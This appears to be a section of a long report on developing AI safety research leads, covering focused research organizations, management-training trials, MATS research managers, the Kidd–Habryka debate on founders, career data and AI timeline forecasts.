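| Searching for gaps, then for founders | Convergent | Coefficient Giving's headhunting | Gaps that the funder can define |
| Early decisions about whether to stop | Convergent | MATS's Funding Evaluation Workshop | Agreement on what counts as failure |

Matching co-founders has been the hardest part of the talent investor model to reproduce in AI safety. Entrepreneur First can recruit from every industry that might support a technology company, and a pair that fails can usually split up and try again. Catalyze had far fewer people to choose from, and most of its organizations ended up with a solo founder.

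Paid time for planning should be easier to copy, because it doesn't need a large pool of founders. A MATS resident with a two-year salary has roughly what an Activate fellow has, but afterward the fellow can approach hundreds of investors who know nothing about the program and care only about the technology. A resident with a theoretical agenda may have three or four plausible funders, some of whom already advise MATS.

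### What depends on a market or a fixed target

Entrepreneur First can still profit when most of the founders it backs fail, because it owns part of the companies that succeed. Seldon can do the same with start-ups that sell AI security. Nobody can own a share of a nonprofit research group, however valuable its work, so a charitable funder has to treat everything it spends on failed founders as a donation. Such bets may still be worth making, but the funder needs a way other than financial returns to learn which ones succeeded.

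Follow-on funding is also a less informative measure in AI safety. When several unconnected investors put money into an Activate company, each makes a separate judgment and stands to lose money if it is wrong. If most later grants to AI safety groups come from Coefficient Giving, a large funding total mainly reflects the views of one group of grantmakers. An incubator that learned their preferences could raise its total without producing better leads.

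An FRO needs a specific target, even though it doesn't need customers. In the interview with FAS, Marblestone advised founders to say exactly what they would build and why it would be far better than what exists, and not to propose solving "a general area". One FRO in proteomics, the study of proteins, has a target specific enough for outsiders to judge its progress. It set out to make measurements of single cells 100 times cheaper, and by late 2025 it could process more than 27 times as many samples in parallel.

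Some AI safety work has targets nearly as clear. A team could try to build tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips, equipment for verifying a treaty, or monitoring software that catches a stated share of attacks. These projects need engineers more than they need theorists, and perhaps no single company has a reason to make the results freely available. Marblestone and colleagues say they are already looking at how FROs could help control AI systems. Project Tailwind's larger grants could pay for an FRO.

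A person trying to work out what would make a superintelligent system safe can't offer a target like this. Much of the work is finding out what the goal should be, so a milestone set at the start might measure progress on the wrong problem. Gamick told the National Academies that FROs tend to take on engineering problems with a roadmap and fallback options, rather than wholly unpredictable discovery. Convergent lists going straight for a field's biggest intellectual challenge as a common mistake in proposals. By that standard, the ideas Refine's participants were looking for would be a poor basis for an FRO.

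The model therefore suits Iterators and Amplifiers better than Connectors. A Connector could still help define an FRO's goal and leave its management to someone else. But then the person who chose the research question would not control the budget, and the new organization might be run by a capable manager without producing a new research lead.

FROs also require a long commitment from donors who expect AI to change drastically by 2030, since an FRO can take a year or two to plan and fund and then runs for several more. Even the Lean FRO, which has a clear product, switched from yearly to six-month roadmaps in its latest plan because its field was changing too quickly, and decided not to invest in debugging tools because AI agents were making them less important. Founders of an alignment FRO would have to expect at least as much change, so their donors would need to decide in advance how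 much of the original goal the team could abandon and still keep its funding.

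## Management training, coaching and research managers: trials and practice

Some founders of focused research organizations struggled to manage a growing team, and about half of the NIH's Early Independence winners recalled feeling unprepared to manage technical staff. Most AI safety fellows will be no better prepared, because a fellowship gives them practice in running experiments but hardly any in directing people. Programs can teach management or hire research managers to do much of it for the researchers.

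### What a new lead has to learn

Scientists in other fields have the same problem. EMBO (2018), a European organization for life scientists, lists recruitment, budgeting, conflict and mentoring among the duties that new group leaders have often had little training for. In *Profiling leadership*, a small survey in the biological sciences, about 94 percent of research group leaders (31 people) had received no formal training in leading their group.

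Hiring decisions are the hardest for a research lead to undo. A researcher can choose collaborators by reading their papers, but a lead has to predict how someone they barely know will handle a question that is still vague. In a group of three, one bad hire takes up a third of the salary budget.

Delegating is hard for people who are good at the work. They can often run an experiment faster than they can explain it, so they keep the interesting tasks and everyone else waits for them. Ekaterina Shelest, who headed a bioinformatics unit in Leipzig and took EMBO's leadership course, told EMBO that a master's student may know more than the group leader about narrow technical points. Shelest thought the leader should focus on the broader scientific view and ambitious but realistic goals.

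A researcher working alone can keep a plan in their head and change it quickly. In a group, the other members need to know the plan to act on it, and every change may waste some of their work. A lead therefore has to explain what the group is trying to find out and which results would change the plan.

Giving feedback includes telling a talented person that they are spending their time badly. One of Shelest's students was talented and full of new ideas but needed to focus. The course taught Shelest to break the work into smaller tasks, set intermediate goals and meet the student regularly.

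Stopping a project may be harder still. A researcher who drops their own experiment loses some time, but a lead who stops a colleague's project may leave that person without a paper they need for their next job. If the lead proposed the idea, they also have to admit to the whole team that it was a poor one. A three-month fellowship gives people little practice at this, because the program often ends before anyone has to decide whether to stop a project.

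### Trials of mentor training

The most relevant experiments tested training for people who supervise young scientists. Pfund, House and colleagues (2014), in *Training mentors of clinical and translational research scholars*, recruited 283 pairs of mentors and mentees at 16 academic health centers. They randomly assigned 144 of the mentors to eight hours of training, usually in four sessions, and the other 139 to none. Facilitators led discussions of case studies on communication, expectations, mentees' understanding of research, diversity, independence and career development. The mentors had been mentoring for 15 years on average, but only about a fifth had ever had training.

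The main outcome was the mentors' rating of their own skill on a seven-point scale. Three months after the training, trained mentors rated themselves 0.40 points higher than before, and untrained mentors 0.18 points higher. The difference of about a fifth of a point is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and trained mentors may have rated themselves higher because they wanted to believe that the eight-hour course had helped.

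Mentees' ratings are better evidence, since 93 percent of the mentees did not know whether their mentor had been trained. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups when they compared mentees' ratings from before and after the course (P = .20). They did find a significant difference when they asked mentees at the end to rate how much their mentor had changed. By that measure, trained mentors improved by 0.35 points and untrained mentors by 0.16.

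Interviews gave similar results. Among the trained mentors, 87 percent said they had changed at least one thing they did, compared with 42 percent of the others. The difference between the groups was smaller in mentees' reports. Of the mentees with a trained mentor, 68 percent noticed at least one positive change, compared with 57 percent of those without one, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was clearer for two or more changes, which 44 percent of mentees with a trained mentor noticed, compared with 24 percent of the others.

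This is reasonable evidence that a short course changes how some mentors behave. The evidence is weaker for fostering a mentee's independence, the skill that matters most for producing research leads. Mentors' before-and-after ratings of that skill did not improve significantly more with training, though the ratings they and their mentees gave in hindsight did. The mentors were all volunteers, whom Pfund and colleagues found by contacting 1,261 people. Several of the researchers had also written the curriculum they were testing.

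The trial also did not follow mentees for long enough to learn whether they published more or won grants. A later study by a group in the American Southwest and Mountain West, Sood, Shore and colleagues' *Impact of Faculty Mentor Development Intervention on Mentees’ Subjective Career Success*, cites the team's 2024 paper, in which mentor training did not significantly increase mentees' publications, presentations or grants within two years. Most mentees in the later study were clinicians or lecturers with little time for research, so the result may not apply to full-time researchers.

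Sood and colleagues then asked 94 mentees how successful they felt in their careers. All the mentors had access to online modules, and mentors in one randomly chosen group also spent eight hours discussing real cases with an expert. After a year, mentees in that group reported a larger increase in career success, but the difference was barely statistically significant (P = .048), and the researchers could no longer detect it after two years. They had hoped to recruit 150 mentees for each group, but the pandemic prevented it.

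Live discussion seems to make online training more effective. In *Culturally aware mentoring interventions create enduring changes among graduate biomedical faculty* (2026), Byars-Winston and colleagues describe a trial of three versions of a training program with 787 mentors at 33 American universities. Mentors in all three groups improved over 12 months, but those who attended facilitated sessions improved more than those who only studied by themselves. Interviews suggested that mentors changed because they reflected on their own behavior, which they did most in expert-guided peer groups. Since all three groups received some training, the trial can't show how much mentors would have improved with none.

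### Trials of consulting in firms

Economists have run stronger trials in manufacturing, where they can measure output instead of relying on managers' reports of how they feel. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave randomly chosen plants owned by large Indian textile firms free consulting on management practices from an international consulting company. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year compared with control plants, as quality improved and inventories shrank. The treated firms also opened more plants within three years. They seem not to have adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information.

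*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control plants. Firms often blamed a manager's departure or directors' lack of time. AI safety groups could easily lose good habits in the same way, since they are small and their staff change jobs often.

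The Indian study covered only 17 firms, and the consulting had a market price of up to $250,000 for each one treated. Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie (2020), in *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting*, tested two cheaper versions on 159 makers of car parts in Colombia. Consultants first assessed every firm and drew up a plan for improvement. The researchers then divided the firms at random into three groups of 53:

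- **Individual consulting:** a firm received 500 hours of advice on its own, at a cost of about $29,000.
- **Group consulting:** three to eight firms from the same region worked with the consultants together for 408 hours, at a cost of about $10,500 per firm.
- **Control:** a firm received only the assessment and the plan.

Both kinds of consulting raised scores for management practices by 8 to 10 percentage points, from a control average of 56 percent. Only group consulting clearly improved the businesses. Over the next three to four years, government records and surveys showed that firms given group consulting employed 6 to 15 more workers than control firms and had about 30 percent higher sales. The sales gains from individual consulting were smaller and could have been due to chance.

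Innovations for Poverty Action's *Group Consulting Produces Lasting Economic Gains for Auto Parts Firms in Colombia* reports that the advantage lasted. After eight to ten years, firms in the group consulting arm were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to have survived than control firms. Among surviving firms, those in the group arm had 28 percent more employees and 55 percent higher sales than those in the control group. The effect on survival was strongest for firms that had started with the weakest management. The long-term estimates for individual consulting were about half as large and too imprecise to be sure of.

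Group consulting may have worked better because the firms solved problems together. Iacovone and colleagues found that a firm's improvement depended on how much its whole group had learned, not on copying the best firm in the group. The sessions brought together staff who did the same job in different firms, as well as the owners.

The same paper gives a good reason to distrust self-ratings. On a standard management survey, Colombian firms scored 2.50 on average, but their managers believed they deserved 3.76. American managers were closer, with an actual score of 3.32 and a perceived one of 3.57. People who manage badly may not know it, so asking them to rate their own improvement after a course could be misleading.

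| Trial | Who took part | What was compared | Source of the results | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfund and colleagues | 283 mentor–mentee pairs | Eight hours of training or none | Ratings by mentors and mentees | 3 months after training |
| *Culturally aware mentoring interventions create enduring changes among graduate biomedical faculty* | 787 mentors | Facilitated or self-directed training | Rating scales and interviews | 12 months |
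| Sood and colleagues | 94 mentees | Live sessions plus online modules, or modules alone | Mentees' ratings of their own careers | 24 months |
| Bloom and colleagues | 17 textile firms | Individual consulting or control | Productivity, number of plants, practices in use | 9 years |
| Iacovone and colleagues | 159 car-parts firms | Individual consulting, group consulting or assessment only | Government records and surveys | 8–10 years |

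The best evidence therefore comes from the organizations least like an AI safety group, the Colombian firms, which had been in business for 24 years on average and had about 59 employees. They could improve their stock control, accounts and production lines, most of which a four-person research group doesn't have. But the consulting also covered setting goals, planning finances and hiring well, which such a group does need to do.

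The group format looks easy to copy. Berkeley and London each have several small safety organizations whose leads face similar problems, and a consultant could train six of them together in hiring or performance reviews. The Colombian price of $10,500 would pay one researcher for two to three weeks at the rate Geodesic budgeted. Consultants in California would charge more, but the training could still cost much less than a bad hire.

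### Laboratory leadership courses

Evaluations of courses for scientists who run laboratories are much weaker than these trials. EMBO's course, one of the best known, began in 2005. EMBO's *Laboratory Leadership for Group Leaders (and equivalent)* describes four days near Heidelberg in which participants examine their own approach to leadership and learn about communication, conflict and how teams work. Former participants praise it. Farah Ishtiaq, who led a team of seven in India, said the course taught the importance of good feedback and clear expectations. But EMBO doesn't appear to have published a controlled evaluation.

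Oxford researchers made a greater effort to evaluate a course. *Next Generation Leaders Programme* (Kingsley-Smith, Short and colleagues, 2022) followed 26 biomedical researchers, from doctoral students to senior postdocs, through seven half-day workshops over eight months. The participants also ran projects in small teams, which produced a new hospital web page for clinical trials and a careers day, among other things. Nineteen finished, and the pandemic was one of the main reasons others dropped out.

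Participants who finished the program rated themselves better at teamwork, planning, delivering results and inspiring others. On a second questionnaire, which asked more about specific behavior, the changes were too small to matter. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement might have come from eight more months in the job. One participant said the program had shown them "how little empirical evidence there is for a lot of management training", and Kingsley-Smith and colleagues agree that nobody has established an objective way to evaluate such programs.

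All the survey results from a longer course, a 12-month program at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York, are also self-reported. Fattah, Bloom and colleagues (2023, *Building leadership capacity among junior faculty*) asked the program's 76 graduates about its effect on their leadership, and 50 replied.

### Research managers at MATS

MATS gives its fellows a research manager rather than a course. *Research Manager* (2026) describes the job as talking to fellows and mentors to find out what a project needs, commenting on papers, and making sure there is a sound plan for finishing. The manager may also run research meetings, introduce fellows to experts and advise them on careers. MATS offers $130,000 to $180,000 a year for the job in Berkeley. It asks for two to five years' experience across areas that include project management, people management, research and mentoring, so a new research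 manager may have no experience managing people.

Research managers can specialize. Some help fellows become better engineers or present their work more clearly. Others advise on research direction and how the work might reduce risk, which is close to a mentor's job. Those who specialize in management hold fellows to their plans and help mentors manage people.

MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2026) advertises a job leading a team of three or four research managers that supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows, or 5 to 16 per manager if there are four. The senior manager meets each research manager weekly, reports troubled projects, and is responsible for the team's results on fellow feedback, mentor feedback, and the share of milestones that fellows complete.

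All three could look excellent even if no fellow learned to manage anything. If a research manager notices that a project is drifting and gets everyone to agree on a smaller goal, the fellow is more likely to finish the paper, but has watched someone else do a lead's job. For most fellows, having a research manager probably replaces management skill more than it builds it. That is sensible in a 12-week program whose main purpose is research, since learning to plan a team's work would take time from the project.

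A fellow can still learn from being managed well, particularly if they have only had neglectful supervisors. MATS could also let fellows practice managing during the 6-to-12-month extension, for instance by running project meetings while the research manager observes, or by supervising a newcomer for a few weeks and getting the manager's comments. The job pages don't mention this kind of practice.

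Research managers get the most management practice at MATS. Some have gone on to lead their own teams, and some have been credited as co-authors of the papers they supported. They see many projects succeed and fail, and they learn to give difficult feedback to people who know more about the subject than they do. However, they seldom have the authority to choose a research question. MATS is therefore developing two groups, the research managers and the researchers they support, who each have about half of what a research lead needs.

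A new research group could hire a former research manager to work alongside a lead with strong ideas. The lead would choose the questions and direct the researchers, while the manager kept the plan up to date, ran the hiring process and noticed when someone was stuck. With this help, some Connectors who would otherwise be poor leads could run a group. A manager is expensive for a group of three, but several small groups could share one. The lead would still have to decide whom to hire and when to stop a project, because those decisions depend on research judgment.

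### The case that generalists are scarcer than researchers

In spring 2026, Constellation and Kairos, an organization that runs AI safety training programs, argued that the field was training far too few people for jobs like these. They counted more than 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026. They found about seven fellowships for people who don't want to be researchers, with around 300 places spread thinly across many kinds of work.

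Kairos and Constellation were mainly concerned with generalists, a broad group that includes program managers, recruiters, grantmakers, chiefs of staff and founders. An aspiring researcher can build a record by moving from an introductory course through a series of fellowships to a junior job, while an aspiring generalist often runs a university group and then hopes to be hired. Employers are reluctant to give important operational jobs to untested people, and there are few places where generalists can prove themselves. Kairos and Constellation also suspected that AI would automate safety research sooner than most other work, and that extra researchers outside the top tenth now added less than they used to.

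Their best evidence comes from hiring. Organizations told them that an advertisement for a researcher often attracts dozens of qualified people, while one for a generalist may attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five who meet the basic requirements. They based this on their own experience and on conversations with about 30 senior people in the field.

They also answered several objections:

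- **Some of those hundreds of applicants must be suitable.** Kairos and Constellation replied that an experienced accountant or lawyer can do specialist work without knowing much about AI safety. A program manager can't, because the job involves judging which opportunities matter.
- **Research matters more.** They made no claim about which kind of work has more impact. They argued only that a shortage of generalists now does more to stop the field from using its money and ideas.
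- **There may be too little time to train anyone.** In their experience, motivated junior people learn these jobs quickly enough to be useful even if very powerful AI is less than three years away.
- **Research fellowships can produce generalists too.** They said this seldom happens, and that such programs more often turn people with open minds about their careers into researchers.
- **Plenty of people already do this work.** They estimated a few hundred, compared with a few thousand researchers.

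The fellowships had about seven or eight research places for every non-research place. This is close to the balance of existing jobs in the field, where the organizers estimate there are roughly ten times as many researchers as generalists. Many of the people MATS interviewed in 2024 wanted something like 50 Iterators for every 10 Amplifiers, which would call for a somewhat larger share of generalists, though researchers would still outnumber them.

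The hiring evidence is more persuasive, though Kairos and Constellation presented it while recruiting for a new program. Part of the shortage also comes from employers requiring strong commitment to the mission and detailed knowledge of the field. An employer who relaxed those requirements for someone who had managed engineers for ten years might find the search easier.

Even if the argument is right, most generalists won't solve the shortage of people who can supervise research. A recruiter or an events organizer can save a lead a lot of time but can't tell a junior researcher that an experiment is badly designed. In 2025, employers told MATS that they lacked senior supervisors, meaning people with research judgment as well as management skill.

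### The Generator Residency and a course for safety managers

Kairos and Constellation responded with the Generator Residency, which brought 27 residents to Berkeley from June 15 to August 28, 2026. Residents spent the first few weeks meeting people and writing project proposals, then carried out a project alone or in a group, with a budget and advice from experienced generalists and researchers. Some could continue for another three months.

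Two residents organized a workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Another was chief of staff to the founder of a new organization and worked mainly on recruiting. A few did work closer to research, such as building tools for studying the welfare of AI models. Most residents got practice in organizing people or events, but few seem to have managed a team of researchers.

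One resident built a directory that would combine what different programs know about their applicants and participants, with their consent. MATS, Constellation and Kairos were working on an early pilot. The directory is meant for recruiting, but it could also help track what happens to people whom programs narrowly reject.

The organizers hoped that most residents who wanted a job would have a full-time one at a suitable organization within 12 months. The result can't be known until August 2027, and like other placement rates, it won't show how many residents went on to run research teams.

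In the project most relevant to research leads, Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety about their difficulties and found that new managers typically get no training. They learn by trial and error, find an informal mentor, or search for advice on their own. Hajj turned the interviews into a curriculum and began piloting a series of workshops on managing people, with Max Dalton as adviser.

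Nobody appears to have published results from a management or coaching course for AI safety team leads. Hajj's workshops could be the first to produce them, if the organizers plan the measurement early. If 40 new managers signed up, for example, the organizers could randomly choose 20 to attend first. Six months later, they could ask all 40 managers' teams how clearly their manager sets goals, gives feedback and deals with failing projects. The other 20 managers would take the course after the survey.

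A trial that small would detect only a large effect. Pfund and colleagues had seven times as many mentors and still found no significant difference in mentees' before-and-after ratings. But the trial would cost almost nothing beyond the workshops, and later groups could add to the data. The organizers should also record how many staff leave and how long each manager keeps funding a project after it has met its own conditions for stopping, since neither measure depends on opinions of the course.

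## Testimony and career data on becoming independent too early

People in AI safety say that researchers who become independent too early can get little feedback, live from one short grant to the next, miss technical training, manage others without being trained to, or build a group around a bad idea. Most of the evidence is testimony, but studies of scientists and company founders can test some of these claims.

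### Working alone on a grant

John Wentworth, one of the researchers who agreed to read Refine's results, argued for working independently in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. At 29, he set his own agenda and expected to make about $90,000 that year. A grant application took about a day to write, and the decision usually came within a month. But he warned that independence meant self-employment "and everything that goes with it".

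Others had more trouble getting funded. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* is an account by someone who found contributing to research easier than expected and decided after a month to continue, but was turned down for a grant. The researcher then signed up with a food delivery service to cover the rent while waiting for other funders.

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes a four-year attempt that ended the same way. Paul Christiano helped the writer get nine months of funding, but two funds then turned down applications for more. The writer knew of no other promising source and called funding the main requirement because it makes everything else possible. The writer also said that people had treated them well and that nobody else should have acted differently.

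One researcher who commented under *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* said that people had passed around their rejected application, and that another funder made an offer a few months later. This researcher had done some research before quitting their job and advised others to ease into it too. A second commenter had also started that way but found it exhausting alongside a full-time job and children. Easing in lets people find out, while they still have a salary, whether they can tolerate the difficulties of independent research. That tolerance was one of the traits Shimi wanted to select for.

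These accounts date from when AI safety had much less money, so a capable person is now less likely to end up in unrelated work such as delivering pizzas. Short grants remain a problem. Someone with nine months of funding who wants to avoid a gap has to reapply after six or seven months and have something to show by then. AFFINE's organizers thought this pressure pushed newcomers toward the easier parts of the alignment problem. That can't be confirmed from these accounts, because none of the writers also had a long grant for comparison.

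Weak feedback may do more damage. In *leogao's Shortform*, the alignment researcher Leo Gao writes that people make much more progress when they get feedback quickly, and that most well-executed research is useless because it went in the wrong direction. A researcher working alone may not hear about a flawed assumption until they publish, and then only if someone comments, whereas a colleague might have noticed it in the first week. One independent researcher complained of having to chase people for any feedback.

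This harm comes from working alone. People can choose their own research question and still work alongside others, as Constellation's Visiting Fellows and MATS's Anchor residents do. The self-funded researcher in the trial period found that joining a shared project helped, because they didn't want to look lazy in front of the others.

### Missed training, inexperienced managers and poor agendas

A fellow who starts working independently after three months at MATS may have done only one serious project. In a 2025 discussion of MATS's recruitment, one participant argued that technical skill matters more than it used to because good alignment research increasingly requires complicated training setups. Another replied that this was true of only some kinds of research. Both could be right, since someone studying how models learn to deceive probably needs such setups, while a theorist can work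 without them.

A PhD is the traditional way to get that training, but it may not suit work on the most capable models. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety group FAR.AI, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that academic computer science isn't structured to support the teams and computing this work needs. Transformer also notes that AI research moves much faster than fields in which a publishable result can take a whole PhD. For an empirical researcher, a job in a strong team may be the better alternative to early independence.

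Neel Nanda became a lead early by roughly that route. When 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, interviewed him, he had worked on mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) for about four years. He had worked at Anthropic, was leading a team at Google DeepMind and had mentored about 50 people. His example shows that someone can lead after a few years in the field, but it is poor evidence for setting up alone because he had an established company's colleagues and resources.

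Inexperienced managers can harm their staff as well as themselves. A commenter on MATS's 2024 interviews estimated that one manager makes it possible to hire 5 to 10 more Iterators and accounts for about half of a team's output. If that is roughly right, a poor manager can waste several people's time. A junior researcher who has never had a good manager may not recognize poor management, and may later manage their own staff the same way. Joe Hajj's interviews suggest that new managers in AI safety seldom get training that would prevent this. But nobody appears to have published data on staff turnover or complaints broken down by managers' experience, so the size of the harm is unknown.

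A poor agenda also wastes more time once other people work on it. A lead with five staff who spends a year on the wrong question wastes six person-years, compared with one for someone working alone. A bad agenda can also last as long as a funder believes in it. Customers eventually stop paying an ordinary business for something useless, but one of Kidd's critics pointed out that safety nonprofits get their feedback from funders, AI companies and opinion in the San Francisco Bay Area.

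Senior researchers, like new leads, can send newcomers in a bad direction. One commenter recalled that between a third and a half of the projects in MATS's fifth program were on mechanistic interpretability. The commenter had worried that fellows were following a few senior researchers without being able to judge the work's value. MATS later moved away from that concentration. If more people set their own agendas, a mistake by one senior researcher will mislead fewer newcomers, but more of the agendas will probably be bad.

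### Kidd and Habryka on founders

Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*, from November 2025, started the fullest public argument about whether to encourage more people to start organizations. Kidd argued that founders multiply the field's capacity because they recruit, train and employ other people. On the EA Forum, the post puts annual growth in MATS applications at 2.2 times for mentors and 1.8 times for fellows. The amount of research talent reaching the field was growing only 1.25 times a year.

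Kidd wanted the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years. At 1.25 times a year, it would grow only about sixfold. Tenfold growth would require about 1.33 times a year, and 100-fold growth about 1.78. These figures show that many people want to enter the field, but not that a lack of founders keeps them out. A shortage of experienced supervisors would produce the same gap.

The main critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. He agreed that many more people should start organizations but thought Kidd's arguments were weak. Habryka argued that because no market rewards good safety work, founders need their own understanding of the problem to guide them. He expected that if the field simply encouraged young people to start something in AI safety, the usual result would be a company that makes "vaguely safety-adjacent" training environments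 and sells them to the big AI companies. He wanted founders to first demonstrate good strategic judgment by publishing their thinking, or at least to spend a long time with a mentor who had done so.

Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two. Kidd's count is reassuring about the outcome Habryka feared, but it doesn't show how many of the 150 organizations do useful work, which was the larger disagreement.

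#### Can standards survive growth?

Kidd didn't understand the worry that growth would dilute the field, since grantmakers and advanced programs could keep their standards high. Habryka answered that people who feel unfairly excluded start working against the selection process by learning to look like good candidates and pressing for lower standards. Habryka thought this had happened at elite universities. In a memo published the same week, *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out*, Habryka recommended rejecting people early to protect trust within a group.

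Kidd had felt little pressure from rejected applicants and said MATS had raised its bar in every program for four years. As evidence, Kidd cited the fall in the acceptance rate from 33% to 4.3% (about 7% of those who completed every stage). MATS had also become more selective about mentors, accepting all who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026.

Habryka correctly replied that the acceptance rate should be expected to fall if more people are trying to get in for the wrong reasons. A program that takes 100 of 300 applicants has a rate of 33%. If 2,000 unsuitable people also apply and the program picks the same 100, the rate falls to 4.3% and the fellows are no better. A low rate is therefore weak evidence about the people who get places, though it is good evidence that places are scarce.

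They also disagreed about the fellows. Habryka thought that the typical participant had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that by the end of a program half of them couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagreed and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all consistently risen. Habryka suspected that the ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted only machine learning skill. Kidd accepted that fellows probably spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than they had three years earlier, but considered that an improvement. MATS's strategy workshops had attracted little interest.

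Someone who was a fellow in both the fourth and eighth MATS programs partly supported Habryka's view. A few fellows in the eighth seemed never to have thought seriously about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. This person guessed that overall quality had slipped slightly. The fourth program had more very weak fellows, but also more especially impressive ones.

For a program that wants to produce leads, the impressive people matter much more than the average fellow. Another commenter suggested that the early cohorts varied more because MATS had chosen them for their interest in a then-obscure subject. If so, Kidd could be right that the typical fellow has improved, but the share who could set an agenda could still have fallen. The former fellow proposed a short test of basic alignment questions, without internet access or AI help. If MATS gave the same test to every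 cohort, it could check Habryka's claim about what fellows understand.

#### Experience before founding

Nanda said in the discussion that founding a safety organization is very hard and that people should usually get experience in the field first, especially if they want to start a research group. Founders constantly have to decide what is best without a mentor to defer to, and they often get no clear sign when they have decided wrongly. Nanda struggled to think of a successful organization that had no highly experienced co-founder. When someone raised Apollo Research as a possible counterexample, commenters discussed whether its chief operating officer's experience outside AI safety should count.

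Kidd replied that Nanda had published relatively few papers and had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him, but had since become one of the field's most effective mentors. He called it "a bet I would take again". It was a good bet, but its risk was limited because MATS was asking Nanda to supervise fellows for a few months within an existing program and could have stopped inviting him if it had gone badly. A funder who gives an inexperienced founder $2 million has fewer chances to change their mind.

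The two sides disagreed less about research groups than the tone of the argument suggests. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found these groups and often lead their papers. Kidd thought less experienced people could learn on the job mainly in training programs, advocacy groups and product companies, whose founders don't need to be research leads.

### What career data show

Azoulay, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, used American administrative records to find out who starts successful companies. The founders of the fastest-growing 1 in 1,000 new firms were 45 on average when they started them. The results were similar for technology companies and for firms in start-up hubs. Founders who had already worked in their company's industry were much more likely to succeed.

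The result on experience supports Nanda's advice, but it is hard to apply to people changing fields. A 45-year-old security engineer may have managed teams for years but know little about alignment, while a 28-year-old MATS alum may know alignment well but have little management experience. The two might do well as co-founders. Azoulay and colleagues also measured company growth, not research quality.

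Studies of scientists address more directly when a researcher should leave a mentor. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (Rosenfeld and Maksimov, 2022) followed people who kept publishing for years after a PhD and sorted them by how often they still wrote papers with their adviser. The table covers those with at least ten active years.

| Papers with the adviser after the PhD | People | Average h-index | Average citations |
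|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped almost immediately | 599 | 38 | 4,520 |
| Declined over about five years | 364 | 36 | 3,682 |
| Continued at a high rate | 30 | 32 | 2,541 |

People who stopped writing papers with their adviser immediately after the PhD did best, and those who never really stopped had careers about 10 percent shorter. But the groups already differed during the PhD, when the first group wrote 49 percent of their papers with their adviser, compared with 69 percent for those who later continued. Some people in the first group were probably more capable of independent work from the start, which would make their better outcomes partly a selection effect.

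*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured how far scientists moved from their mentor's subjects, using about 500,000 mentor–mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. The study linked papers that later authors had cited together, then measured distance as the number of steps between the mentor's papers and the mentee's.

Mentees who moved a moderate distance from their mentor's topics were cited more than those who stayed very close or went very far. The most successful often began with topics that were a sideline for their mentor and later added their own. In chemistry and neuroscience, people who kept writing many papers with their mentor after the first five years had less impact. In physics, lower impact was instead associated with heavy collaboration during the first five years. In all three fields, mentees did better if they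 worked with more of their mentor's other collaborators.

Xing and colleagues found that mentees of highly cited mentors went on to have more impact themselves. But the computer scientists who stayed most dependent had advisers with an average h-index 9 to 10 percent higher than the other groups' advisers. Training with a famous mentor may be useful but make it harder to become independent later.

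Neither study can show what happens to people who become independent without much training. Everyone Rosenfeld and Maksimov followed had a PhD. Xing and colleagues included only scientists with at least 20 papers, and their analysis of collaboration required careers of 30 years or more. Someone who became independent too early, failed and left wouldn't appear in either. Winners of the NIH's Early Independence Award are a better comparison, but even they skipped only the postdoc.

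Both studies also measure success by citations, which don't show whether someone can lead a group. Citation counts and the ability to lead may be related, though. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (2010) found that mathematicians who trained more students tended to do better on other measures of academic success.

The findings fit a gradual route to leadership better than an abrupt one. A fellow could train with a strong mentor, take up a question that the mentor finds interesting but isn't pursuing, and keep the mentor's contacts after they stop working together. Gradient routing developed somewhat like this. Fellows can start this process during a MATS extension, though an extension is short compared with the years these scientists took.

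### The case for haste

Some people don't expect to have those years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define its arrival as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

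AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for AI that could replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little change. METR then estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by scores on an internal index, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR guessed that AI now accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed, which implies that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

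In August, the forecasters' most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of an effect this large by November. METR's estimate is uncertain, and the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. But the forecasters used more than one method, and these mostly gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028.

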